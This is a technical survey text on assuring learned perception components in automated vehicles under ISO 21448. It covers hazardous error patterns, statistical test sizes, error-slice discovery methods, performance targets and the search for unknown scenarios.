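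In STEAM, a hazardous error sequence is a series of errors over time that leads to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for example "the detector misses the obstacle in at least 24 of 56 images". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of hazardous vehicle behaviours, for example "braking stops for more than two seconds in total while the car approaches an obstacle". Slightly weak or briefly interrupted braking falls outside the pattern if the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards.

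STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two questions:

| | Affects what the sensors receive | Does not affect what the sensors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Affects whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction, for a car with a camera |
| Does not affect this | The obstacle's colour | The analysis can ignore these |

Triggering conditions can appear only in the left-hand column. An obstacle's colour may cause the detector to miss the obstacle, but it doesn't change the impact. A slippery road makes the same miss more dangerous without affecting the detector, so a list of triggering conditions alone would leave it out.

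### MoSAFE: working back from the collision

The companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), calculates which error patterns are dangerous. It starts from the collision and works back towards the detector:

1. The team uses HAZOP guide words to find deviations from an intended behaviour. For "brake for a stationary car", these include interrupted braking and insufficient braking.
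2. It builds a simple model of the car's motion, adds the deviation, and calculates when a collision follows and how severe it would be.
3. It models the conventional software between the detector and the brakes, and works out which detector errors could produce the dangerous deviation.
4. At the learned detector, the calculation stops. The team measures how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in test data.
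5. It compares the resulting risk with the acceptance criterion and changes the system if the risk is too high.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example is a car that drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary one. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop five metres short after 15 seconds. It can brake at up to 8 m/s². Suppose the braking stops for T seconds when the car has slowed to speed v and is v²/2 + 5 metres from the obstacle. In the worst case the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption and then brakes as hard as it can. It hits the obstacle if

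vT + T²/2 + (v + T)²/16 > v²/2 + 5.

The shortest interruption that can cause a collision lasts 1.97 seconds. It occurs when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres from the obstacle. At the start of the manoeuvre, the car could go almost seven seconds without braking before a collision became unavoidable. The danger therefore depends on when the error occurs as well as how long it lasts.

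Longer interruptions allow more severe collisions. The table gives the shortest totals that could lead to each class of injury on the severity scale of ISO 26262:

| Severity | Impact speed | Total interruption, at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | From 1.97 s |
| S1 | 5.3–7.8 m/s | From 2.29 s |
| S2 | 7.8–10.3 m/s | From 2.76 s |
| S3 | Above 10.3 m/s | From 3.57 s |

Several short interruptions in braking are never worse than a single interruption of the same total length at the worst moment. In one example, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single well-placed interruption of 2.39 seconds has the same effect. The team can therefore consider only the total time without braking. If it divides the time into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, a collision requires at least 19 steps without braking.

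The next step back is the tracker, a conventional program that follows objects from one image to the next. It keeps an object on its list for a few images after the detector loses it, so short gaps do not affect braking. The exact set of detector errors that get past the tracker is hard to define, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use all sequences with at least 19 misses in 150 images, a larger and simpler set that is sure to contain it. Some of these sequences are harmless, so the resulting limit is stricter than necessary.

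### The case study: how many misses cause a crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on their own driving software, which detects objects with a laser scanner and a neural network. They ran the software in a detailed simulator whose braking behaviour closely matched that of the real car on a test track. With its parameters set to match this car, the model predicted that seven consecutive missed frames would be safe. Once the tracker has seen the obstacle, it can bridge another nine missed frames, for a total of 16.

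They then deleted the obstacle from the detector's output for a number of consecutive frames, at the moment the model identified as worst, and repeated each test 100 times:

| Consecutive missed frames | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The model was conservative by seven frames, mainly because it was based on the car accelerating at its maximum rate during the interruption. The car normally stops within 56 frames in this scenario, so the makers could limit the risk by limiting the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in 24 or more of those frames. The 500 simulations took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Without the model, the team would have had to try many more sequences to find the dangerous ones.

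A miss rate per frame can't replace this limit. Two detectors could each miss 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least 24 of 56 frames is less than one in a billion. If the second misses one obstacle in ten in every frame and always sees the others, that probability is 10%. Both would get the same score on a test that reports only the average miss rate. With MoSAFE, SMIRK's developers could replace their single limit on runs of five images with a separate limit for each distance, calculated from the car's speed and brakes.

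The case study shows how long a gap in detections the software can tolerate, but not how often the detector produces such a gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima inserted the misses themselves, in one scenario on a straight path. They report that the same approach worked for several other scenarios they modelled, such as braking for a slower vehicle that merges ahead, but they leave steering errors to future work. The method also needs a point in the system where people can state what the detector's output means. If a car consists mostly of neural networks that pass each other arrays of numbers without such a meaning, the team cannot work back through it.

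### Statistical evidence in place of causes

ISO 21448 allows for the possibility that no one can list every triggering condition. Its later clauses cover unknown scenarios, and it permits numerical criteria. A team can therefore admit that it does not know why its detector misses some pedestrians and still argue that the misses are rare enough.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further and argue that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. They propose dividing the expected conditions into classes, such as by type of road user, road layout and weather. For each class, the team measures how often the dangerous error pattern occurs, multiplies that rate by how often the car meets the class, and adds up the products. In the low-sun example, the sum of 116 misses includes the 96 without a named cause, and it would be just as valid if the sun had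 not caused the other 20.

This is a strong reply to the complaint that causes are missing, because the acceptance criterion concerns the amount of risk, not its explanation. However, the total is correct only if the test images in each class resemble those the car will meet, which is hard to guarantee if the features that matter are unknown. A rate that is too high also gives developers little idea of what to change, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima grant that knowing the cause can help with the repair and strengthen the safety case.

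Under this approach, the team still uses lists of conditions, but to choose the classes and the test data. Czarnecki and Kuwajima name the CV-HAZOP checklist as one source. Omitting a condition from the list matters less than it would in a purely causal analysis, because the misses that condition causes still count towards the total, as long as it is as common in the tests as on the road.

### Bayesian networks for uncertain triggers

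A Bayesian network can represent a condition that raises the error rate without determining the outcome. The low-sun table already contains the smallest possible example, an arrow from "low sun" to "missed pedestrian" with the probabilities 5% and 1%. Bayes' rule turns the arrow around and gives the probability that the sun was low when a miss occurred:

P(low sun | miss) = 0.04 × 0.05 / 0.0116 ≈ 17%.

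A larger network can include conditions that affect each other. In winter, for instance, the sun is lower and people wear darker coats. A team that considered only the sun might blame it for misses caused by the coats. A network that includes both conditions can separate their effects if the data contain enough encounters of each kind.

Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), supervised partly at the car supplier Bosch, applies such networks to vehicle detection with laser scanners. He objects that traditional safety analyses rely mainly on experts, produce a model that nobody updates, and make assumptions that may not hold on the road. For example, fault trees treat their basic events as independent.

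In Adee's approach, experts first draw a network of the triggering conditions they suspect. In the case study, these included vehicles hidden behind others, reflections and the weather. One algorithm checks the experts' assumptions against recorded data. Another uses hypothesis tests to pick out scenes that may indicate a condition missing from the network. This search identified traffic density as a possible new triggering condition, so Adee added it and repeated the analysis. Dense traffic may matter partly because vehicles hide one another, so the new condition might overlap with one the experts had already included.

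Adee distinguishes the effects of chance, of too little knowledge, and of complete ignorance, where nobody has thought of a relevant condition. A network can express the first two as probabilities. Its discovery step can reduce complete ignorance, as it did with traffic density, but he accepts that such ignorance can never be ruled out on open roads. He also discusses rare events and the difficulty of proving causation as limits of his work.

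### Automated searches for weak groups

Developers can also use a program to search for the conditions. Machine-learning researchers use the term "error slice" for a group of inputs that share some feature and on which a model does unusually badly. Early search programs clustered the model's errors by similarity, and people or another program then described each cluster. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) report in *HiBug2* that these methods often have difficulty producing coherent groups.

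Gannamaneni and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried three such programs on the CelebA portraits. The top group from one of them, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the people the network had missed, far too broad a mixture to suggest a remedy. In their own method, safety experts first choose a set of attributes. A second network, CLIP, which compares pictures with text, then labels each picture with these attributes, and a search program ranks the combinations with high error rates.

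CLIP makes mistakes too, and these can hide a weakness. It labelled 7,393 pictures as women in hats, and the error rate among them was only 38%. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 pictures per attribute by hand to estimate how reliable CLIP's labels were. Their correction reduced the group to about 4,435 pictures, or 60%. If the wrongly labelled 40% had an error rate of about 4%, close to that of the remaining pictures, the rate x for the real group follows from

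0.38 = 0.6x + 0.4 × 0.04,

which gives about 61%. The true figure, from human labels, was 69%. With this correction, the method's seven highest-ranked groups included the six that a search with human labels ranked highest. But it can find weaknesses only along the attributes on its list, so somebody still has to think of hats.

Portraits are also an easier case than roads. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods designed to classify whole images are poorly suited to detectors, because the object and its immediate surroundings matter most in detection. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, designed GH-ESD for detectors. It uses a language model to generate possible difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", and draws others from descriptions of the images. A second model then scores how well each object fits each possible difficulty. GH-ESD keeps a difficulty if the detector's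 errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

To test it, three computer-vision researchers examined the detectors' errors in more than 12,000 images and defined 21 groups. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning errors to these groups and to a similar set for image segmentation. The table compares GH-ESD with HiBug2, the strongest earlier method in the test:

| | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
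| Groups proposed | 3,666 | 102 |
| Proposed groups related to one of the experts' groups | 36% | 74% |
| Experts' groups found | 71% | 90% |
| Correct examples among the ten ranked highest for a group | 63% | 73% |

HiBug2 proposed so many groups because it combines up to three attributes, and 2,770 of its groups used three. A safety team could read 102 proposals in a day, but hardly 3,666. The results can also help with repairs. GH-ESD identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weak group, and Zhang and colleagues gave such images more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles, a standard score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training that treated all bicycle images alike raised it only to 28.6.

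The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because it measures how well the program finds groups that experts had already named. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues corrected every detector error outside these groups, which removed the errors nobody could describe. The same language model that helped to propose the groups also judged whether they matched the experts' groups. On the last measure in the table, proposals from the model's general knowledge alone scored 62%, while proposals from the images alone scored 21%. The program therefore did best in this test at suggesting difficulties that a well-informed person might also have listed.

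A plausible description can also be wrong about the cause. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that many programs take their explanations from a separate language model that has no access to how the tested network reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* instead uses networks that first predict concepts people understand and then derive the answer from these alone. For a pedestrian detector, the concepts might be "legs visible" or "upright". An engineer can change one concept and see whether the answer changes, which links the explanation directly to the error. *CB-SLICE* reports that this recovers known biases better than earlier methods. But developers have to build the network this way from the start, and an existing detector like SMIRK's lacks such concepts.

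All of these searches depend on the images they are given. SMIRK's development data contain no children, so no search of those images could reveal that the detector misses children. Having a few relevant images may not be enough either. GH-ESD's result for cars largely hidden by trees was inconclusive because its 12,000 images contained too few such cars.

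## How much test evidence a performance target needs in each condition

To argue that a detector's unexplained mistakes are rare enough, a team needs to set a maximum acceptable rate and run a test large enough to show that the detector meets it. The detector has to meet this limit in rain and at long range as well as on average, but most test collections contain few examples of such conditions.

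### From rear-end collisions to a limit for the detector

ISO 21448 starts with an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk that counts as reasonable for the whole vehicle. The team turns this into a validation target, such as a distance the car must drive without a certain event. For a single part, such as a detector, the team derives a performance target, which limits that part's error rate.

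Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, follow the standard's own example, an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for nothing:

1. The team chooses a benchmark. The example uses the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause, on the principle that the brake should not cause more of them than people do.
2. It calculates the acceptance criterion. The distance all vehicles drive in a year, divided by the number of rear-end collisions, gives the average distance between collisions. A safety factor can make the criterion stricter.
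3. It chooses a statistical model. The example assumes that needless stops occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate.
4. It calculates the test distance. If the acceptable rate is r events per kilometre, and the team tolerates a probability δ of passing a car that is only just too bad, the car must drive τ = −ln(δ)/r kilometres without a needless stop.

As an invented example, suppose people have one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres. With δ = 5%, −ln(δ) is about 3, so the car must drive 6 million kilometres without once braking needlessly. If it fails, the team can't simply drive further to make up for it, because that would give a bad car extra chances to pass.

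This target treats every needless stop as a collision. An annex of the standard lets the team divide r by the probability that a stop leads to harm. If another car is close behind in one needless stop out of five, and its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in four, one needless stop in 20 causes a collision. The team can then accept one needless stop per 100,000 kilometres, and the test shrinks to 300,000 kilometres.

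Perception software like SMIRK's examines an image only after a radar alert, so its limit on wrong braking can be stated per alert. If the radar reports something other than a pedestrian once every 10 kilometres, there are 10,000 such alerts in 100,000 kilometres. The software may brake wrongly after only one of them, or 0.01%.

Most of the inputs to this calculation are matters of judgement. The benchmark is strict because few needless stops end in a collision, but lenient because an emergency brake can't prevent all the collisions that people cause. The standard requires a safety factor of at least 1 but doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, and a team that wanted 99% would have to drive more than four times as far. The probability that a car is close behind may also depend on the system, since a detector that gives most of its false alarms in dense city traffic will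 cause more collisions per needless stop than one that gives them on empty roads.

### From a HAZOP row to a reliability figure

In their HAZOP-like analysis of an underwater vehicle, Qi and colleagues proposed keeping the accuracy for critical objects above "X" but gave no value for X. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to derive such a figure. Its example is a simulated vehicle that inspects underwater structures and must keep a safe distance from them.

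1. A HAZOP row covers the data that flow from object detection to path planning. For the guide word "wrong value", the cause is misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation and a collision with the structure.
2. The analysts write out the chain of events from the misclassification to the loss of a safe distance.
3. They combine such chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures can cause the unwanted event at the top. An "or" gate means that any one of several failures is enough, and an "and" gate that all of them must happen together.
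4. They set a tolerable probability for the top event and work down the tree, trying different ways of dividing it among the components.
5. The share left for the classifier becomes its limit, stated as the probability of misclassification per random input.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in one approach out of 10,000, and thruster failures account for half of that. This leaves one in 20,000 for perception. If a sonar misses one in 100 of the detector's mistakes, the detector is allowed to misclassify the structure in (1/20,000) ÷ (1/100) = 0.5% of approaches. This calculation is valid only if the sonar is no more likely to fail when the camera does. Murky water full of particles could invalidate it by impairing both sensors at once.

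"Misclassification" gave the HAZOP team nothing to inspect or repair, but it is more useful in a fault tree, which needs only its probability, and the team can measure that. The weak point is the number at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest setting it to match the record of human divers and remote operators, but they warn that the statistics may not exist and urge the industry to collect them. So the procedure shows where X comes from but doesn't give its value.

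They also propose a way to estimate the probability of misclassification. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that all images in a cell should have the same correct answer. They then estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell and weight each cell by how likely the vehicle is to encounter it. The method takes the correct answer from labelled data in the cell or, if there is none, from a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions.

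That vote is a serious weakness for inputs the developers never collected. If SMIRK's detector consistently failed to recognise children, the vote in a cell of unlabelled child images would be "no pedestrian", and the method would count every miss as correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in regions where the model performs very badly. In one of their artificial examples, the method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, while an ordinary test gave 1.8%. They attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness to small changes in its input, but the lower figure also depends on assumptions an ordinary test doesn't need.

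### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the team wants to show that a detector's error rate is no higher than α. The best possible result is a test without any errors. If the true rate were just above α, the probability of n independent trials without an error would be about (1 − α)ⁿ. The team wants this to be at most δ, so that a detector that misses its target will rarely pass by luck:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

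Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln(δ). Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials. For small α the result is close to 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit on the error rate | Error-free trials needed at δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
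| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

A limit a thousand times stricter therefore needs about a thousand times as many trials. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer trials. At the 1% limit, reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of trials only from 299 to 528.

These are the minimum numbers of trials, and a detector that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. Even with a true error rate of 0.1%, it fails about one test in four. The team can allow one error if it decides this before testing, but it then needs 473 trials.

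### Why video frames are not independent trials

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the 299 trials are independent. Half a minute of video at ten images a second contains about that many images, but they are not independent trials, because misses of the same pedestrian tend to come together. SMIRK has a separate limit on runs of images for this reason.

The detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in every image, and always finds the others, is an extreme case of how counting images can mislead. Each encounter lasts four seconds and gives 40 images, so eight encounters give 320 images, which seems enough to support a limit of 1%. The probability that the detector finds all eight pedestrians, and so passes, is 0.9⁸, or 43%, even though its error rate is ten times the limit. The test was supposed to pass such a detector at most 5% of the time.

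Real detectors are less consistent than this, so 40 images of one pedestrian count as more than one trial but far fewer than 40. Unless someone measures how strongly the images depend on each other, the cautious choice is to count the whole sequence as one trial. Even that may overcount if several sequences come from one car on one rainy afternoon.

### How a good average can hide a bad condition

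The overall error rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs, so it can't be higher than the rate in the worst condition. A detector that meets its limit in every condition therefore also meets it for any mixture of them. But a detector can meet the limit overall and still exceed it in one condition. If a condition makes up a share π of all encounters and the overall rate is R, the rate in that condition can be as high as R/π. With an overall rate of 1%, the detector could be wrong 25% of the time in a condition that makes up 4% of encounters, if it made no mistakes anywhere else.

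Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a measured example. They trained a detector of the YOLO family on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found:

| Condition | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
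| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

Leaving out all 22 people in fog would have raised the overall share by just 0.04 percentage points, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Only 22 people were in the fog sample, but a standard 95% interval for the share found runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the 65% for clear days. A small sample can show that a detector is bad in some condition, but showing that it is good takes hundreds of trials or more. The interval assumes that the 22 people are independent trials, but some of them may have been in the same image.

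Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate and its uncertainty separately for each situation, then combine the estimates by how often each situation occurs. For people, the combined estimate was still 65.3%, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the simple average because it included the uncertainty about rare situations. Developers can use the uncertainty for each situation to decide where to collect more data. For trucks on foggy nights, the detector missed the only example. The method estimates a detection rate of 33%, mostly because it starts from an assumption of 50%, and marks the estimate as highly uncertain.

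### Moving a threshold to another condition

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. ISO 21448 mentions performance targets without defining them, so they set their own for detectors that find cars in laser scanner (LiDAR) data. Their target covers false detections, not missed cars. They calculated the share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame (one complete scan), and the average of these shares over all frames had to stay below a limit.

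Each detector was an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, a common type for laser data, which Patel and Jung trained separately. They used two measures of uncertainty. One rises when the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, and the other rises when the networks' confidence scores for the presence of a car are low. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more wrong detections but also discards more detections of real cars.

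The data came from the KITTI road collection and from nuScenes, whose recordings consist of scenes of about 20 seconds. The test has these steps:

1. Select a threshold on data from one condition, such as near cars. The selection method guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that the detector meets the limit in that condition.
2. Apply the same threshold to data from another condition, such as far cars.
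3. Calculate a confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections there.
4. Compare the interval with the limit. If the whole interval lies at or below the limit, the target is "applicable" in the new condition. If it lies entirely above, the target is "not applicable". If it includes values on both sides, the outcome is "not determined".

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars on both collections, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two collections. Switching collections also changes the sensor, location and detector, so that transfer served as a control. Before computing any results, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added 5% and 10% to explore where the test would reach a decision. They split the data randomly in five ways. They had too little data to select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

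### What Patel and Jung found

The results depend heavily on what counts as a trial:

| | Counted in frames | Counted in recorded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 240 | 240 |
| Applicable or not applicable | 168 | 5 |
| "Not applicable" outcomes | Several, mainly for far cars, rain and the change of collection | None |
| Smallest limit with any decision | 1% | 10% |

When evidence was counted in frames, moving a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only change that made the 1% target clearly not applicable in all five divisions of the data. Some changes in distance did so in one or three of the five divisions, and rain did so only at the looser limits. At 10%, moving a threshold from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain usually broke the limit for at least one of the uncertainty measures, but the reverse moves never did.

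When Patel and Jung counted sequences instead of frames, all five decisions were "applicable", both at 10% and on nuScenes. They also kept whole sequences together while still counting frames, to test whether the difference came from similar frames appearing in both the selection and test data. The clearest "not applicable" results remained, so the difference comes from the assumed number of trials, which is too high when each frame counts as a separate trial. The changes in the error rate may well be real, but the data can't support the stated 5% error probability.

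Meeting the 1% target also meant discarding most of the correct detections. Thresholds that stayed applicable after a move accepted at most 29% of them. Thresholds selected in the same condition kept a median of no more than 33%, so the move was not the main cause. A threshold that rejects nearly every detection meets the target automatically, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. The nuScenes ensemble had also found only 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold was applied. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the path-planning software.

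In rain, a common quality score gave no warning. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These moves broke the 10% limit:

| Threshold moved | AUROC before and after | Wrong detections before and after, before any rejection |
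|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

For far cars, AUROC fell as expected. In rain it rose slightly, yet the average share of wrong detections per frame went from 9% to 17%. AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones, not how many are wrong. In rain, the ratio of wrong to correct detections rose from 33:67 to 42:58, a factor of about 1.47. If a threshold filters both kinds as well as before, the ratio among accepted detections rises by the same factor. Patel and Jung found that 12% of all accepted detections were wrong in clear weather, a ratio of 0.136. The ratio in rain should then be about 0.20, or 17% wrong, which is what they measured. The average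 per frame rose more because the wrong detections were also distributed differently over the frames.

The rain result comes from frames of only 24 rainy scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. Patel and Jung tested one type of detector and one way of measuring uncertainty, and they trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. A commercial system would have different rates.

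### What twelve rain sequences could show

After Patel and Jung had divided the data, each part contained between nine and 12 rain scenes. The zero-failure formula, solved for α, gives the lowest limit that n flawless sequences can support:

α = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 12 sequences and δ = 5%, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%. Patel and Jung use δ/2 when they test a threshold because their interval is two-sided, which raises the figure to 26%. Twelve rain scenes without a wrong detection would therefore not rule out a detector that is wrong in a fifth of such scenes. Using all 24 scenes together at δ = 5% would only lower the figure from 22% to 12%.

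To support a limit of 1%, the team would need at least 299 rain scenes to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. At 20 seconds each, these 667 scenes come to less than four hours of recording, but most of the effort would go into finding 667 sufficiently different occasions in the rain.

A team can reduce the number of scenes it has to record by going out when the condition it needs is present. If rain makes up 5% of driving, recording at random takes about 13,300 scenes to obtain 667 with rain, while recording only in rain takes 667. To calculate the overall rate, the team must then weight the rain result by how often rain normally occurs. The same applies to fog, dusk or any other condition the team can recognise beforehand.

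If data show that a target does not apply in rain, the developers can set a separate threshold for rain, provided the car can reliably detect rain. They can also exclude rain from the operational design domain. If the outcome is "not determined", Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified and recording more sequences. If an argument relies on several conditions at once, the developers also have to divide δ among them. With ten conditions, each needs δ = 0.5%, which raises the number of flawless trials required at the 1% limit from 299 to 528.

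### Proposals for cheaper validation

For automated cars, the calculated distances soon become too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways of reducing them. One is the division by the probability of harm used above, and another is simply to accept less confidence, which they consider hard to justify. The table covers the other eight:

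| Proposal | How it saves driving | What it assumes or still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Count a more frequent precursor | The team counts false predictions of a collision and multiplies by the share that lead to braking | The share, often estimated from older recordings, also holds for the new system |
| Redundant channels | Each channel gets a much looser target | The channels do not fail for the same reasons |
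| Sequential testing | The team checks results continuously and need not restart after one failure | Both hypotheses it compares are at least as strict as the acceptance criterion |
| Bayesian statistics | Knowledge of earlier cars replaces some of the driving | There is no agreed way to turn such knowledge into numbers, and small software changes can alter a system's behaviour |
| Demanding routes | Failures occur more often, and weights correct for the unusual routes | Nobody has shown how to calculate the weights for real roads |
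| Extreme value analysis | Near misses allow an estimate of how often real failures occur | Rare failures follow the pattern of the near misses, and the measure of "near" is suitable |
| Replayed drives | New software runs on old recordings | The sensors are the same, or somebody has validated a conversion |
| Scenario-based testing | The team tests selected scenarios and multiplies the failures by how often each occurs | The scenarios cover what matters, and behaviour changes smoothly between the tested values |

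Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing the most. To show directly that a function fails less than once in a million trials, a team needs about 3 million trials. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 trials, they will fail together once in a million, and about 3,000 trials per channel are enough. But if one in 20 of each channel's failures has a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain, they will fail together once in 20,000 trials, which is 50 times the target rate. Two learned detectors with similar training images could easily share that many failures.

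Bayesian methods can reduce the distance without adding any evidence. They start with a prior, an assumption about how likely each failure rate is before the test. A flat prior treats all rates as equally likely and gives the usual distance of 3.0/r for 95% confidence. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice when nothing is known, gives more weight to very low rates, which reduces the distance by 36%, to 1.9/r. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include real knowledge from earlier systems.

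At a 1% error probability, sequential testing can get below the zero-failure distance only if the team accepts that even good cars will fail the test more than 92% of the time. Its main advantage is that one failure doesn't force the team to start again.

Extreme value analysis is more promising. In published studies of driving data, it produced collision rates consistent with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test. For a pedestrian detector, a near miss might be an image in which the detector's confidence barely exceeds the threshold. The method would not help with a detector that is confidently wrong, because it would produce no near misses to count.

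Scenario-based testing assumes that a component that works in two similar conditions also works in the conditions between them, which is doubtful for learned components. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian with the sun at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, the team has to assume that it would also do so at 15. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not hold in general, and an earlier survey they cite found no method that guarantees it.

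They conclude that none of the ten proposals is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can entirely replace real driving. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They consider the proposals based on precursors and extreme values especially worth pursuing because both also show how a system comes close to failing.

Herd and colleagues suggest collecting some of the trials on the road by running the learned component in "shadow mode", where it processes real sensor data but does not influence the car. This could supply many independent drives at little extra cost. The method assumes a roughly constant error rate within each situation, a correct record of which situation the car was in, and a way to determine the right answer. When the researchers deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog improved although the detector had not.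 Even a few misassigned results visibly changed that estimate, while the estimate for snowy nights, which rested on much more data, changed only moderately.

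## Unlisted scenarios, field monitoring and retraining

A test in rain or fog measures errors in a condition somebody has already named. Cars also encounter situations that nobody on the team thought of, and some of these are dangerous. ISO 21448 requires the team to search for them before release, to argue that the risk from any it has not found is low, and to keep monitoring for them once the car is in use.

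### The four scenario areas

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the team knows them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples here are for an emergency brake:

| Area | Scenario | Example | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An adult stands in the lane at noon, and the car stops | Confirm by testing |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A low sun hides a pedestrian, and the car brakes too late | Change the function until the risk is acceptable |
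| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The detector misses a person in a carnival costume, which nobody considered | Search, and show that the remaining risk is low |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The detector finds a person on stilts, whom nobody considered either | None |

Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario in area 3 can matter more than a thousand rare ones, so a team may discover many scenarios and still make little progress. Delseny and colleagues note that the aim is to reduce the unsafe areas while keeping the system reasonably available.

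SOTIF's four areas fit a learned component poorly. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun, whether that scenario belongs in area 1 or area 2 depends on the miss rate the team accepts. A team can also know a scenario, such as a child in SMIRK's lane, without knowing whether the detector fails in it.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) draws a more useful distinction, based on an annex to the 2019 version of the standard. An unknown critical scenario involves either a factor nobody has listed or a combination of listed factors that nobody has considered. A program can search for combinations by varying the listed factors, but new factors have to come from observations on the road or from what people already know.

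### Ways of searching before release

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk. One is random driving, in which the vehicle meets conditions as often as it will in customers' hands. This can reveal a factor that nobody has identified, but finding a rare failure requires a lot of driving. Suppose a condition occurs once in 100,000 kilometres and the detector misses the pedestrian in one of every 20 such encounters. The miss then happens once in 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, the team must drive 6 million kilometres to have a 95% chance that it occurs at least once, and somebody must also notice it when it does.

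Simulation is much cheaper, and clause 11 of the standard, on unknown scenarios, suggests varying a scenario's parameters systematically or at random. The team then needs to know which values are realistic and how common they are. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure for Singapore's road authority that takes these values from recorded traffic. Analysts split the recordings into elementary events, estimate a probability distribution for each parameter, and draw new scenarios from these distributions, with extra weight on the dangerous extremes. They run the scenarios in a simulator and repeat some on a test track and on real roads.

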